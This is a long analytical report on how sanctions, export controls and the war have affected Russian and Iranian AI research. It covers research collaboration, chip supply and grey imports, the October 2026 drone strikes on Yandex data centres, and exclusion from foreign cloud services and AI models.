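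CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, let its agreements with Russia run until they expired in 2024, but joint work fell sharply before then. Zhang and colleagues found that Russia had always ranked between fifth and seventh among the countries working with CERN until it dropped to eighth in 2022 and 16th in 2023.

Among the four fields examined closely, collaboration mostly continued along its earlier trends in soil science, astronomy and pure mathematics, but not in particle physics. Joint work with NASA also kept growing. Most governments had cut agreements between states and institutions but left individual scientists free to work together. AI resembles mathematics more than particle physics in this respect, because two people can write an AI paper without a treaty or a shared accelerator.

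The move away from the West started before the invasion and then sped up. Among researchers who stayed in Russia, Ding puts the share of collaborations with Western and Northern Europe at 40.7% in 2013, 35.0% in 2021 and 30.0% in 2023, so it fell almost as much in the last two years as in the previous eight. The share with East and South-East Asia, mainly China, rose from 5.5% to 12.6% over the decade. In engineering, China's share rose from 1.4% before 2014 to 12.9% after 2022. But Ding's "stayed" group excludes anyone who gave a foreign address after 2014, which probably makes Russian science look more cut off from the West than it was.

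China has become Russia's leading research partner, mostly because Russia's collaboration with other countries declined. Times Higher Education's *Russian research ‘increasingly isolated’ amid Ukraine war* cites figures from Clarivate, which runs Web of Science, showing that work with China made up 7.1% of the Russian total in 2021, 7.7% in 2022 and 7.4% in 2023. In *Fragmentation of Global Science and the Role of BRICS*, Valitova, Sheresheva and Oskin, who all work in Moscow, found that Russia's position in the world's co-authorship network for semiconductor research had weakened markedly since 2022.

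### Conferences and treason trials

Conference papers fell faster than journal papers, which matters for AI because the field publishes its best work at conferences. Science|Business counted about 35,000 conference papers with a Russia-based author in 2021, 20,000 in 2022 and 10,597 in 2023 up to mid-November. In one physics series, which had published more papers by Russians since 2000 than any other venue, the count fell from nearly 6,000 to 1,023 and then to 106.

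Attending conferences abroad became harder for Russian researchers. Russian bank cards stopped working in Europe, visas became hard to get, and flights through Turkey or the Emirates cost two or three times as much. The science ministry also announced in 2022 that it would no longer count international conferences when it assessed scientists. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service writes in *Russia continues losing its brains* that university staff now need approval to attend events in 49 "unfriendly" countries. Ukraine is a party to the war, so this claim warrants some caution.

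Fear may be another reason. Anatoly Maslov, a 76-year-old physicist in Russia's hypersonic missile programme, went on trial for treason behind closed doors in June 2023, accused of passing secrets to China. His colleagues wrote in a public letter that he had only spoken at international conferences and joined international projects. Dmitry Kolker, a physicist under similar suspicion, died in the custody of the Federal Security Service (FSB) in 2022, after officers took him from a cancer clinic. Both cases concerned China, so even contact with a country Russia was courting carried a risk.

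Scientists disagree about how much the treason trials contributed to the withdrawal. Andrey Kalinichev, a Russian-born researcher in France, blames them for much of it. An anonymous scientist inside Russia told Science|Business that travel costs and visas were the main reasons and that fear of a treason charge was not an important one. Both may be right about their own fields. Neither Maslov nor Kolker worked on AI, and a machine-learning researcher probably has less to fear than a missile engineer, unless the research is for drones.

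### The turn to military AI

Russia's government calls its goal "sovereign AI", meaning AI under national control. In March 2025 T-invariant, a news site run by émigré Russian academics, argued in *“Sovereign” Means Military* that in practice this is military AI. The site points out that guiding a drone takes far less computing power than training a chatbot, so a country short of chips can still compete. The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology and ITMO University in St Petersburg, two of the country's strongest technical universities, have set up centres for research on drone swarms.

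Moscow State University's newest supercomputer, MSU-270, is its first that researchers at other institutions cannot freely use. It serves an AI institute under Katerina Tikhonova, Vladimir Putin's daughter, who named drones and the oil and gas industry as priorities. An unnamed employee of a supercomputer company speculated to T-invariant that FSB cryptographers might be using it. In April 2026 the university added an AI faculty, according to T-invariant's *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips* (2026).

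In October 2026 the Ukrainian think tank Kontur attempted a survey, *Russia's AI industry fuels the war*, which listed 106 companies and institutions. Of these, 34 develop AI for drones, ground robots or weapons, 13 make computer-vision systems, and 12 are universities or research institutes that work on military AI. Their main products for drones are navigation without satellites and software that recognises people and vehicles. Kontur knows of no fully autonomous Russian drone.

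The survey shows that military AI work is widespread, but not what share of Russian AI research is military. Kontur sorted its 106 entries into six groups, including weapons, surveillance, censorship and state funders, with none for ordinary civilian software. It also has no earlier survey for comparison, so the growth since 2022 has to be inferred from new institutes and government statements.

Russian laboratories still publish at the leading AI conferences, so Kontur goes too far in claiming that Russia is not trying to make progress in fundamental research. T-invariant also oversimplifies by equating sovereign AI with military AI. When Putin used the term "sovereign AI" in November 2024, he was replying to a complaint that foreign chatbots spread "left-liberal" ideas among young Russians, and he praised Sber and Yandex for their work. According to Bondar's more balanced account for the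 Center for Strategic and International Studies (2026), Russia adapts foreign open-weight models into civil government and military applications instead of building large models from scratch.

Some of the decline in papers could also be due to researchers moving into secret military work. An engineer who moves from a university group to a drone project may still invent new methods but will rarely be allowed to publish them.

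### Papers at AI conferences

There seems to be no study of AI researchers like Sánchez Bachiller's study of economists. The closest is HSE's count of papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2020 to 2025, which is the best source for comparing national output in 2021 and 2025. Skoltech, which ranks first among Russian universities in that count, says its researchers published more than 300 papers at top-tier AI conferences between 2020 and 2026. It did so despite losing its partnership with MIT and almost a third of its faculty.

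Yandex Research had 15 papers at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2025: seven at ICML, five at NeurIPS and three at ICLR. Some of its papers that year had co-authors at ETH Zurich and at an AI university in Abu Dhabi, so the company still has research contacts abroad.

These numbers show that strong groups remain, but not that Russia has kept its place. NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2021, so a country had to more than double its count to keep its share. The science ministry's national count rose by about a third after 2023, roughly in line with the growth of the conferences.

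Russians also still attend conferences in person. HSE University staff and students presented their work at ICLR in Rio de Janeiro, according to the university's *HSE FCS Researchers Showcase AI and Bioinformatics Breakthroughs at ICLR 2026* (2026). RTU MIREA (2025), a technical university in Moscow, sent a professor to the NeurIPS site in Mexico City. Neither trip required a US or European visa, whereas the main NeurIPS site in 2025 was in San Diego.

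## What happened to Russia's supply of AI chips and computing power?

Russia lost its direct supply of advanced chips within weeks of the invasion. Intermediaries have since replaced part of it, at higher prices and in irregular amounts. Researchers felt the loss slowly because Yandex and Sber had installed most of their AI hardware shortly before the war and kept using it. By 2026 most of those machines were about five years old, and in October that year Ukrainian drones hit the data centres that housed Yandex's three machines.

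### How the controls work

The Nvidia A100, the GPU in all three Yandex supercomputers, shows how the American export controls apply. An American company designs it, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan, so a distributor in Dubai could once have sold a crate of them to Moscow without any of them passing through the United States. Such a sale now meets American law in this order:

1. The Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled goods in ten categories. From 24 February 2022 exporters needed a licence to send Russia anything in seven of them, including electronics, computers and telecommunications. The other three followed in April.
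2. The department refuses nearly all of these applications.
3. The chip falls under American controls even though it comes from Taiwan. Under the "foreign direct product rule", this happens when a listed item is the direct product of controlled American software or technology, or when a factory makes it with essential equipment that is itself such a product.
4. The distributor in Dubai therefore needs an American licence if it knows that the chip is going to Russia.

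A stricter version of the rule applies to sales to the Russian military and covers nearly all goods, listed or not.

Almost every advanced chip factory uses American design software or production equipment, so US export controls cover nearly all advanced chips. TSMC complies because the Commerce Department can cut off a company that breaks the rules, and TSMC could not run its factories for long without American tools.

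The department exempted countries that adopted similar controls, which gave allies a good reason to do so. The European Union banned exports of advanced electronics and computers to Russia the next day. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan soon imposed bans too. South Korea and Taiwan dominate the production of high-end chips, and Japan is strong in the materials and tools for making them, as To Vima explains. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

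In August 2022 the US government also told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the A100 and its successor, the H100, to Russia or China. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Russia, so the main effect was on China, the most obvious alternative source for Russian buyers.

The weak point in the sanctions is that a seller may not know where its chips will end up. Nvidia can turn away a customer in Moscow, but it cannot easily tell that a trading company in Hong Kong or Mumbai plans to resell the chips to Russia. The intermediary orders in its own name, the goods travel through one or more other countries, and Russia appears in the paperwork only for the last leg, if at all.

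### Trade data and grey imports

The best measure of the controls' effect is a Wall Street Journal analysis of United Nations trade data, carried by To Vima. Russia's imports of GPUs and other chips essential for AI were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war. The share supplied by China and Hong Kong rose from about 22% in 2021 to 92% in 2024.

China and Hong Kong's share of these imports rose from 22% in 2021 to 92% in 2024, but the figures imply that their sales to Russia fell by about a third. For every $100 of these parts that Russia imported in 2021, about $22 worth came from China and Hong Kong and $78 worth from everywhere else. For every $100 imported in 2021, Russia imported only $16 worth in 2024, of which China and Hong Kong supplied about $14.70. Sales from everywhere else fell by 98%.

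Other evidence shows that a lot of equipment still reaches Russia. Kontur reports that more than $416 million of computer equipment and servers arrived through India alone in 2024. It also estimates that Russia has obtained about $4 billion of export-controlled chips from more than 6,000 companies since 2022, and that sanctioned microelectronics cost double their pre-war price.

Both sets of figures can be right, partly because they cover different goods. Customs statistics classify goods by product code, and normally count a GPU inside a finished server as part of a computer, not as a chip. The Journal's percentages suggest that its category leaves out most of the Indian servers. If it included them, they would have to fit within the 8% of imports that did not come from China or Hong Kong, so total imports in the category would have been at least $5.2 billion in 2024 and more than $32 billion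 before the 84% fall. The earlier figure would be about a tenth of everything Russia imported in 2021, which is not believable for a few kinds of computer part.

Re-exports also make Russia's chip imports hard to measure. Russia stopped publishing detailed customs statistics in 2022, so UN figures for its later imports rest largely on what other countries report sending there. A box of GPUs that goes from Hong Kong to Turkey and is then driven to Russia may never be recorded as an export to Russia.

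A few large deals can also make up much of a year's trade, and the route they use can close as soon as the press reports it. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that the Mumbai pharmaceutical company Shreya Life Sciences had sent Russia about 1,100 of Dell's most advanced AI servers between April and August, worth some $300 million. If Kontur's total includes that deal, one company accounts for most of the Indian trade. Servers of that type hold eight AI chips each, so the shipments would have contained almost 9,000 chips, more than twice as many as Yandex's three supercomputers combined.

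Sanctions have made Russia's imports of the American chips needed for training small, expensive and hard to plan around. AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report, goes too far in stating that sanctions have halted these imports.

Neither the trade data nor the grey-import totals measure computing power. Spending is a poor substitute, because both the price and the performance of chips changed. If Russian buyers paid double for GPUs, as Kontur finds for microelectronics in general, an 84% fall in spending means a fall of about 92% in the number of parts. But a chip sold in 2024 is far more powerful than one sold in 2021. The figures also don't show how much of the equipment went to AI research rather than to other uses, such as a bank's back office.

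Training a large model depends on more than the total supply of chips. The work is spread over thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results, so they need to be of the same kind and close together, with fast links between them. Kontur's $4 billion from 6,000 suppliers averages under $700,000 each, although the total includes many chips unrelated to AI. Equipment that arrives in lots of that size can run finished models or support university experiments, but it is hard to assemble into one large training cluster. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive who now works in London, told the Journal that "the crucial problem is buying them at scale".

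### An ageing stock

Export controls limit how many new chips enter Russia, but researchers can still use the working chips already there. That stock changes each year as some chips fail and others arrive.

Russia's stock of AI chips was unusually new when the export controls began. Yandex had switched on its Lyapunov supercomputer in December 2020 and the faster Chervonenkis and Galushkin in June 2021 (Antipov, 2026, *Главные машины «Яндекса» уцелели. Теперь их срочно расселяют по разным площадкам*). Together they contain 3,776 A100s. For a year or two, Russian researchers with access to these machines had nearly the best hardware available, so studies whose data end in 2023 or 2024 probably miss most of the harm from the chip bans.

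Chip failures alone would shrink Russia's stock slowly. If 5% of the 3,776 chips failed each year (a rate chosen only for illustration) and none were replaced, about 2,900 would remain after five years. Russia loses more by falling behind competitors abroad, who buy chips that do more work for the same electricity and hold more data. Each A100 in Lyapunov has 40 gigabytes of memory, while each H200 in Kazakhstan's newest clusters has 141. A Russian team therefore has to split a large model across more chips, which then spend more of their time passing data to one another.

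The Top500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of equations in a test called Linpack. In November 2021 Russia had seven machines on the list and had just climbed from 11th to 8th place among countries by total performance, according to ICT.Moscow's *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance* (2021). In November 2026 it had five machines on the list, according to OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026).

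| Machine | Owner | Rank, Nov 2021 | Rank, June 2026 | Rank, Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 19 | 101 | 107 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 36 | 134 | 140 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 40 | 161 | 172 |
| Christofari Neo | Sber | 43 | 167 | 181 |
| Christofari | Sber | 72 | 257 | 273 |
| Lomonosov-2 | Moscow State University | 241 | off the list | off the list |
| Grom | MTS, a telecoms company | 294 | off the list | off the list |

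No new Russian machine has joined the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers since 2021, and the scores of Yandex's machines have not changed. One of them, Chervonenkis, recorded 21.53 petaflops (quadrillion calculations a second) in TOP500 (2021), about a twentieth of the speed of the world's leading machine at the time. It is now about a hundredth as fast as the leading machine.

Chervonenkis fell six places between June and November 2026, compared with an average of nine per half-year before that. But only 27 new machines entered the list, which TOP500 (2026), the organisers' note on the results, calls a historic low. The smaller drop therefore doesn't mean that the decline is slowing.

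Listing in the Top500 is voluntary, and the American companies that train the largest models mostly don't submit their machines, so Russia is further behind than its ranks imply. But the list may also miss Russian machines, because owners of smuggled chips have good reason to stay off it. The AI servers that Bloomberg traced would have made a far faster machine than Chervonenkis if one buyer had connected them all, but no such machine has appeared on the list. Moscow State University's MSU-270 is missing too. The Top500 is therefore good evidence that Russia's known machines have aged, but weaker evidence that Russia has built nothing since.

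### The strikes of October 2026

Kyiv described its strikes on Yandex data centres as retaliation for Russian attacks on similar targets in Ukraine. Ukraine had not previously included Russian data centres in its air campaign, according to *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026).

Three of the company's sites were hit within four days:

- **Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, night of 7–8 October.** Yandex stopped all work there. The site housed Chervonenkis and Lyapunov.
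- **Kaluga, south-west of Moscow, 9 October.** The strike disabled several modules of the data centre. Yandex said it was very hard to give a timeline for repairs, and its shares fell about 4%, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026).
- **Vladimir, east of Moscow, night of 10–11 October.** Yandex stopped all work there too. The site housed Galushkin.

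*Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis* (Meduza, 2026) reports that the strikes closed two of Yandex's six large data centres and damaged a third. Yandex had regularly practised switching off one centre and moving its work to the other five, but it was not prepared for this much damage. Its cloud service went into emergency mode, and the company advised customers to rent space from its competitors. Taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and some glucose monitors failed.

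Sanctions made the damage worse. DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), an analysis by a research group at Aalto University and the University of Oxford, notes that Western sanctions and Moscow's data rules had concentrated critical Russian systems in domestic data centres. The group judged that this left Russia more exposed than Ukraine.

For more than two weeks, nobody outside Yandex knew whether the supercomputers had survived. T-invariant interviewed four computing specialists for an article that Meduza republished as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). All four thought Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage, based on how the buildings are cooled. Yandex uses "direct free cooling", in which fans draw in outside air, filter it and blow it across the servers. During a fire, the same fans can draw in smoke.

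A fire could ruin servers it never reached. Soot is mostly carbon, which conducts electricity, and the metal tracks on a server's circuit board are so close together that a few particles can short-circuit the board and burn it out. Smoke can also corrode the connections. Liquid-cooled equipment is safer, and Yandex had begun to install some in the summer of 2026, but the specialists doubted that it had finished. They expected cleaning to take months and replacing damaged Nvidia chips to take years.

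On 26 October Yandex contradicted them in a statement carried by the state news agency RIA Novosti in *"Яндекс" сообщил, что его суперкомпьютеры не пострадали при атаках* (2026). The company said that all three machines were undamaged and would keep running its services and training its language models at separate new sites. Yandex loses little by separating them, because each was already a self-contained cluster. Antipov notes that the company has not disclosed the new addresses.

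The only evidence that the machines are intact is Yandex's own statement, and the company had reason to sound confident because its share price was falling. But the specialists based their view on the design of the buildings and had not inspected any equipment, and there would be little point in moving three wrecked supercomputers. Yandex is probably mostly right, though "undamaged" could include racks that needed cleaning. The November Top500 list shows the same speeds as before the strikes, but this doesn't settle the question because the list carries forward old test results, even for machines that are packed away.

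The sites hit in October held about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Not all of that capacity was lost, since part of the Kaluga site kept working, and most of the capacity was ordinary storage and web servers. The newspaper cites a report in the Russian daily *Kommersant* that full repairs could take up to six months.

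Yandex restored its services much sooner than its buildings. It moved its most important systems to reserve sites, and the digital ministry helped it find more space. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that the company permanently lost nearly 3% of its cloud customers' data, which it blamed on critical damage to equipment and on customers who had kept no backups on the platform. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that Yandex has since opened new cloud zones at secret locations and made backups the default.

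The clearest loss to AI research was time. Russia's three fastest known training machines were out of use for at least two and a half weeks, and reinstalling them took longer. Yandex had also used up its spare capacity, and with payments and taxis failing, experiments were probably not the priority. If soot had destroyed the chips, the loss would have been far greater than from the same fire in Germany or Japan, because a Russian company can't simply order 3,776 replacements.

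### Ways round

Soon after the strikes, Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services permit it. This is a sharp change for a government that had spent years bringing data back to Russia. Neither Sber nor Yandex has disclosed whether it will move anything abroad, according to AsiaOne.

Kazakhstan is the obvious destination for Russian companies seeking computing power abroad. It borders Russia, trades freely with Russia and the West, and can still buy Nvidia's chips. Yandex set up servers there in 2024, and VK, which owns VKontakte, has two cloud zones in the country. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told Putin at Sber's AI conference in Moscow on 26 November that Sber and Yandex were welcome in the Kazakh market.

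Kazakhstan also has newer hardware. Its two machines on the Top500, Alem.Cloud and AI-Farabium, rank 110th and 128th and use Nvidia H200s, a generation newer than anything in the Russian machines on the list. In October T-invariant's article warned that Russia might fall behind Kazakhstan in AI as early as November. Russia is still ahead on the Top500, where the three Yandex machines total 50.4 petaflops and the two Kazakh ones 38.4. But the list's benchmark, Linpack, uses more precise arithmetic than AI training needs, so it understates the advantage of newer chips.

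The gap is likely to close soon. Freedom Holding, a large Kazakh financial group, announced a $2 billion AI centre in October during a visit by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It said it was ordering a first cluster of up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At the usual eight chips per server, that is up to 2,400 chips, each two generations newer than an A100. The cluster would probably outperform all three Yandex supercomputers combined at training AI models.

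Russians may not be able to use it. Freedom's founder, Timur Turlov, was born in Russia but gave up his citizenship in 2022 and cut his business ties there. He has a lot to lose if he upsets the US government, which can attach conditions to chip exports and sanction companies. Russian firms can realistically rent ordinary servers in Kazakhstan to protect their data from drones, but renting thousands of the newest Nvidia chips there would quickly attract American attention, and a Russian laboratory that depended on them could suddenly lose access.

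Buying Chinese chips would let Russia avoid depending on the United States, and at the start of 2025 Putin ordered the government and Sber to work with China on AI. In May 2026 Sber's chief executive, German Gref, went to China to discuss access to the country's most advanced AI chips. A person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive. Neither side has explained why, but a shortage is probably reason enough, because China's factories cannot make as many of these chips as its own AI companies want. Chinese suppliers with customers in the West also risk American sanctions if they sell to Russia. Even if Russia got the chips, its engineers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's hardware.

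With more chips, Russia would face other shortages. Putin told the conference in November that a lack of electricity, power grids and complex components was becoming a bottleneck and would take "new, massive investments" to overcome. Electricity limits Russia's plans more than its current research. Yandex's *Supercomputers* gives Chervonenkis a power draw of 583 kilowatts, under 1% of the design capacity of the Kaluga site. Only a much larger set of machines would strain the grid, and Russia has not been able to buy one.

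Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture capital in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. Turlov put the cost of Freedom's first cluster at hundreds of millions of dollars, so all the venture capital Russian AI companies raised that year would have paid for only a small part of it. Sber, Russia's largest bank, could afford a cluster of that size, but it would still need someone willing to sell it the chips.

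## What is lost when cloud services, software and foreign AI models are cut off?

A laboratory that cannot buy GPUs can usually rent them by the hour, and AI researchers also get much of what they work with over the internet. American companies supply most of these services and can cut off a whole country in a day.

### What researchers depend on

A doctoral student testing a new training method starts with other people's software. She downloads a library such as PyTorch, which handles the mathematics of neural networks, and finds a rival team's code on GitHub. She may need Docker, which packages a program with everything it depends on, to run that code the way the other team did. She tries small experiments in a notebook, a web page that runs code on a remote machine, and uses a bank card to rent GPUs for the final runs. By 2026 an AI system probably writes much of her code, starts the experiments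 and checks the results for mistakes.

A country that is cut off can replace open-source software more easily than cloud computing or foreign AI models. Anyone with a copy of an open-source library can pass it on, and a university in Kazan can host its own code, although foreign colleagues are unlikely to look for it there. Rented GPUs can't be copied, so researchers who lose access to them need other hardware. The leading American AI models run only on servers that their makers control, so users lose access entirely when a company closes their accounts.

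### Russia

The big suppliers stopped taking new Russian business within three weeks of the invasion. Oracle suspended its operations on 2 March 2022, and Microsoft stopped new sales on 4 March. Amazon's cloud division stopped accepting new Russian customers on 8 March, and Google's did the same on 10 March, the day Visa and Mastercard cards issued in Russia stopped working abroad. No American or European rule then banned cloud sales to ordinary Russian customers. At first, most existing cloud customers kept their accounts, so new research groups lost more than established ones.

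Legal bans followed slowly:

- In October 2022 the European Union banned IT consultancy for Russian organisations. In December 2023 it added software for managing companies and for industrial design, and the following March Microsoft told Russian business customers that it would close their access to many cloud products.
- In June 2024 the US Treasury extended its ban on services to Russia to IT consultancy and design, and to some IT support and cloud services, in OFAC's *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14071*. The ban took effect on 12 September, according to the law firm Orrick's *Sweeping New US Sanctions and Export Controls Intensify Pressure on Russia* (2024). Its cloud provisions cover much the same business and design software as the European ban, and do not mention GPUs.
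- In October 2025 the EU adopted its 19th package of sanctions, which does deal with AI directly. Crowell & Moring's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025), another law firm's summary, lists access to AI models and to platforms for training, fine-tuning or running them, as well as GPU computing. The ban applies from 25 November 2025.

American companies had already left, so the European ban takes away no American services that the Russian state or Russian organisations could still easily buy. It does bind European suppliers, including Nebius, Yandex's former parent. Its wording refers to the government and to entities, so it covers a Moscow university but apparently not a student there using a personal account.

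Russia had domestic clouds, mainly those of Yandex and Sber, so the withdrawal of foreign providers did not stop research, but it did remove the most obvious backup. When drones hit Yandex's data centres in October 2026, companies in Russia could not move their work to Amazon or Google, as companies in most other countries could have.

### Iran and General License D-2

Iranian researchers have faced such refusals for much longer. In July 2019 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed private repositories and paid features from accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea, citing American trade law. Public code stayed available, but teams could no longer use the site for unpublished work. GitHub applied for a licence from OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, and announced in January 2021 that it could again offer Iranian developers all its services, including paid accounts. The company said that persuading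 the Treasury had taken two years. Few smaller companies would do the same for a market that brings in almost no money.

A general licence is supposed to make such applications unnecessary. OFAC's *General License D-2*, issued in September 2022 during mass protests in Iran, allows Americans to supply free or paid internet communication services. It lists messaging, social media, video calls, collaboration platforms, online learning and automated translation, and permits cloud services that support these or any other lawful dealing. In May 2024 the Treasury moved its terms, with some changes, into the permanent regulations, which replaced D-2, though people still cite it (OFAC, 2024).

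The licence has large gaps for AI research. It does not mention AI models or rented GPUs, and training a neural network is hard to describe as communication. Iran's government may receive only services that are free and available to the general public. Most leading Iranian universities belong to the state, so a cautious lawyer would probably forbid their laboratories from opening paid accounts. The 2024 revision excluded powerful laptops and desktop computers, and the licence does not cover hardware components, which presumably include graphics cards sold separately. Another general licence lets American universities teach Iranians online, but in science and engineering only at introductory undergraduate level, so a course on training language models would need individual permission.

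Even services that seem to qualify are often unavailable. Jafarbeklou's essay *The Right to Science Under Siege*, on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, describes attempts to reach foreign services from ordinary home connections in Tehran in December 2025. Some, including Docker, blocked the connection. Others, including OpenAI's, loaded but did not accept Iranian phone numbers for registration. Payment was also an obstacle because Iranian banks are cut off from SWIFT.

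Jafarbeklou, a legal researcher in Iran, argues that the main cause is companies' over-compliance with sanctions. Checking whether a user is a student or a sanctioned body costs money, and Iranian academics bring in almost no revenue, so a blanket ban is the cheapest policy. The essay proposes that OFAC send large technology companies "comfort letters" promising not to punish them for giving Iranians free scientific and programming tools.

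OFAC's guidance supports part of this argument. Companies may sell Iranians word-processing software but not payroll software, and every program in a bundle has to qualify separately. A cloud company with hundreds of products would need to check each one. American banks may process payments for permitted services, but they may not debit or credit an Iranian account, so even a willing seller has trouble getting paid.

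Over-compliance explains the refusal of translation or teaching tools much better than the refusal of GPUs. A comfort letter could reassure Docker, but Google would need a new licence to rent a cluster to a state university in Tehran. Jafarbeklou also lists GitHub's code libraries as blocked, which is puzzling given the 2021 licence, and the essay's screenshots are of other services. The tests are one person's attempts over a single month, before Iran's own internet shutdowns of 2026 made foreign blocks a secondary problem. They show that the blocks exist, but not how many researchers they stop.

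### Which countries the AI companies exclude

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each list the places where their models are available. A place missing from a company's list has no authorised access to its models. The table compares the lists as they stood between April and June 2026, using OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* and Google's list of regions for its Gemini developer tools.

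| Place | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, Belarus, Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea | No | No | No |
| Mainland China, Hong Kong | No | No | No |
| Venezuela | No | No | Yes |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | Yes | No | No |
| Ethiopia, Libya, Sudan, Yemen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ukraine | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |

The Ukrainian exceptions are presumably the territories that Russia occupies.

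Sanctions law doesn't explain the whole table. The United States has no general ban on dealings with China, and it ended most of its sanctions on Syria in mid-2025, yet all three companies still left both out a year later. Their disagreements over Venezuela and Ethiopia suggest that each company judges risk for itself. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives security reasons: authoritarian governments can force companies to share data, and competitors could use Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic now refuses any organisation that is more than half owned by companies based in an excluded place, wherever it operates. This bars a Russian company's subsidiary in Yerevan, but a Russian engineer who moves there alone can open an account, which gives people one more reason to leave Russia.

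Payment is another barrier. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company will block anyone who pays with a method from an excluded country.

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass model safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone on 12 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). Because the order applied by nationality, it barred Russians who had emigrated to London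 as well as those still in Moscow, and it also barred their British colleagues.

### Did the exclusion of ChatGPT work?

In the best-known test, *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) examined whether scientists in excluded countries used the first version of ChatGPT less than scientists elsewhere. They could not see who had accounts, so they looked for ChatGPT's style in the abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review.

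Researchers took abstracts written before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish them, trained four standard text classifiers to distinguish the two versions, and averaged the classifiers' results. ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve", and avoided others. The combined classifier was more accurate than two commercial detectors, including on 70 papers whose authors had declared using AI. It also flagged between 2% and 4.5% of the abstracts posted before ChatGPT's release, which is a fair estimate of its false positive rate.

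By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 22% of abstracts from China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, for ChatGPT use, compared with 11% of those from countries with legal access. Over the whole period to March 2024, use in excluded countries was 7.9 percentage points higher than in countries with legal access in biology and medicine, and 2.2 points higher on a preprint server that mainly covers computer science, mathematics and physics. Scientists who write in a second language gain more from an editing tool, so Bao and colleagues also compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still 2.2 points higher in the excluded countries.

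The study shows convincingly that the exclusion did not keep scientists from polishing their English, but it is much weaker evidence about AI research in sanctioned states. More than 80% of the preprints from excluded countries were Chinese, and China does not share Russia's problems with bank cards or Iran's problems with banks. In the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT was almost certainly the model involved, use did not differ significantly between the two groups of countries. The gap opened later, and the last seven months of the data come after Baidu released its Ernie Bot to the Chinese public, so some of the extra "ChatGPT" use may have been Ernie. The data also end before July 2024, when OpenAI tightened its blocks.

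Later work on programming suggests the opposite. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in Python, the main language of machine learning, and applied it to code on GitHub. They estimated that at the end of 2024 AI wrote about 30% of American developers' new Python functions, compared with 24% for German, 15% for Russian and 12% for Chinese developers. Russia and China, the only excluded countries among the six compared, had the lowest shares.

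Exclusion may not be the cause, since a detector may miss code from Chinese models, and habits differ. But the contrast with Bao and colleagues' findings makes sense. A scientist who polishes a few abstracts a year can use a free account or almost any chatbot, whereas a programmer uses an AI system all day and probably needs a reliable paid subscription. AI research is much closer to the programmer's work.

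### A nuisance or a growing handicap?

The argument that these cuts are only a nuisance rests on open-weight models. Once a laboratory has downloaded one, no company or government can take it back. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind the leading American models. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* reports that a Chinese model matched a top American one on important cybersecurity tests just as the June controls ended. Leading Russian companies already build on Chinese models. Last spring's best model is good enough for a student writing ordinary experiment code.

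The opposing argument is that a small difference between models will matter more as AI does more of the research. If, for illustration, the best American model makes a team 1.5 times as fast and the best open-weight model makes it 1.4 times as fast, a team cut off from the American model works at 93% of its rival's pace, which is a minor handicap. If AI comes to do most of the work and those speedups rise to 6 and 4 times, the team works at 67% of its rival's pace and falls further behind every year.

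Nobody has measured these speeds for sanctioned laboratories, so I can only guess at the size of the handicap. I expect it to be real but still modest for most Russian groups at the end of 2026, because few of them were competing at the front of the field.

Open weights also help least where sanctions have already done the most damage. Downloading a model is free, but running a large one takes several powerful GPUs, and an AI system that writes code and checks experiments can occupy them all day. A laboratory in Boston can use Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers for that work and keep its own GPUs for training. A laboratory in Tehran has to choose between running the model and training its own, unless a Chinese company will run the model for it. It would then depend on foreign servers again, and on Chinese developers continuing to publish their best models, which they have no obligation to do.

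## How far have Russian models and hardware replaced foreign ones?

Russia now has its own large language models and a long official list of domestic software, but it cannot make advanced chips. Less of the technology is Russian the closer it is to the hardware.

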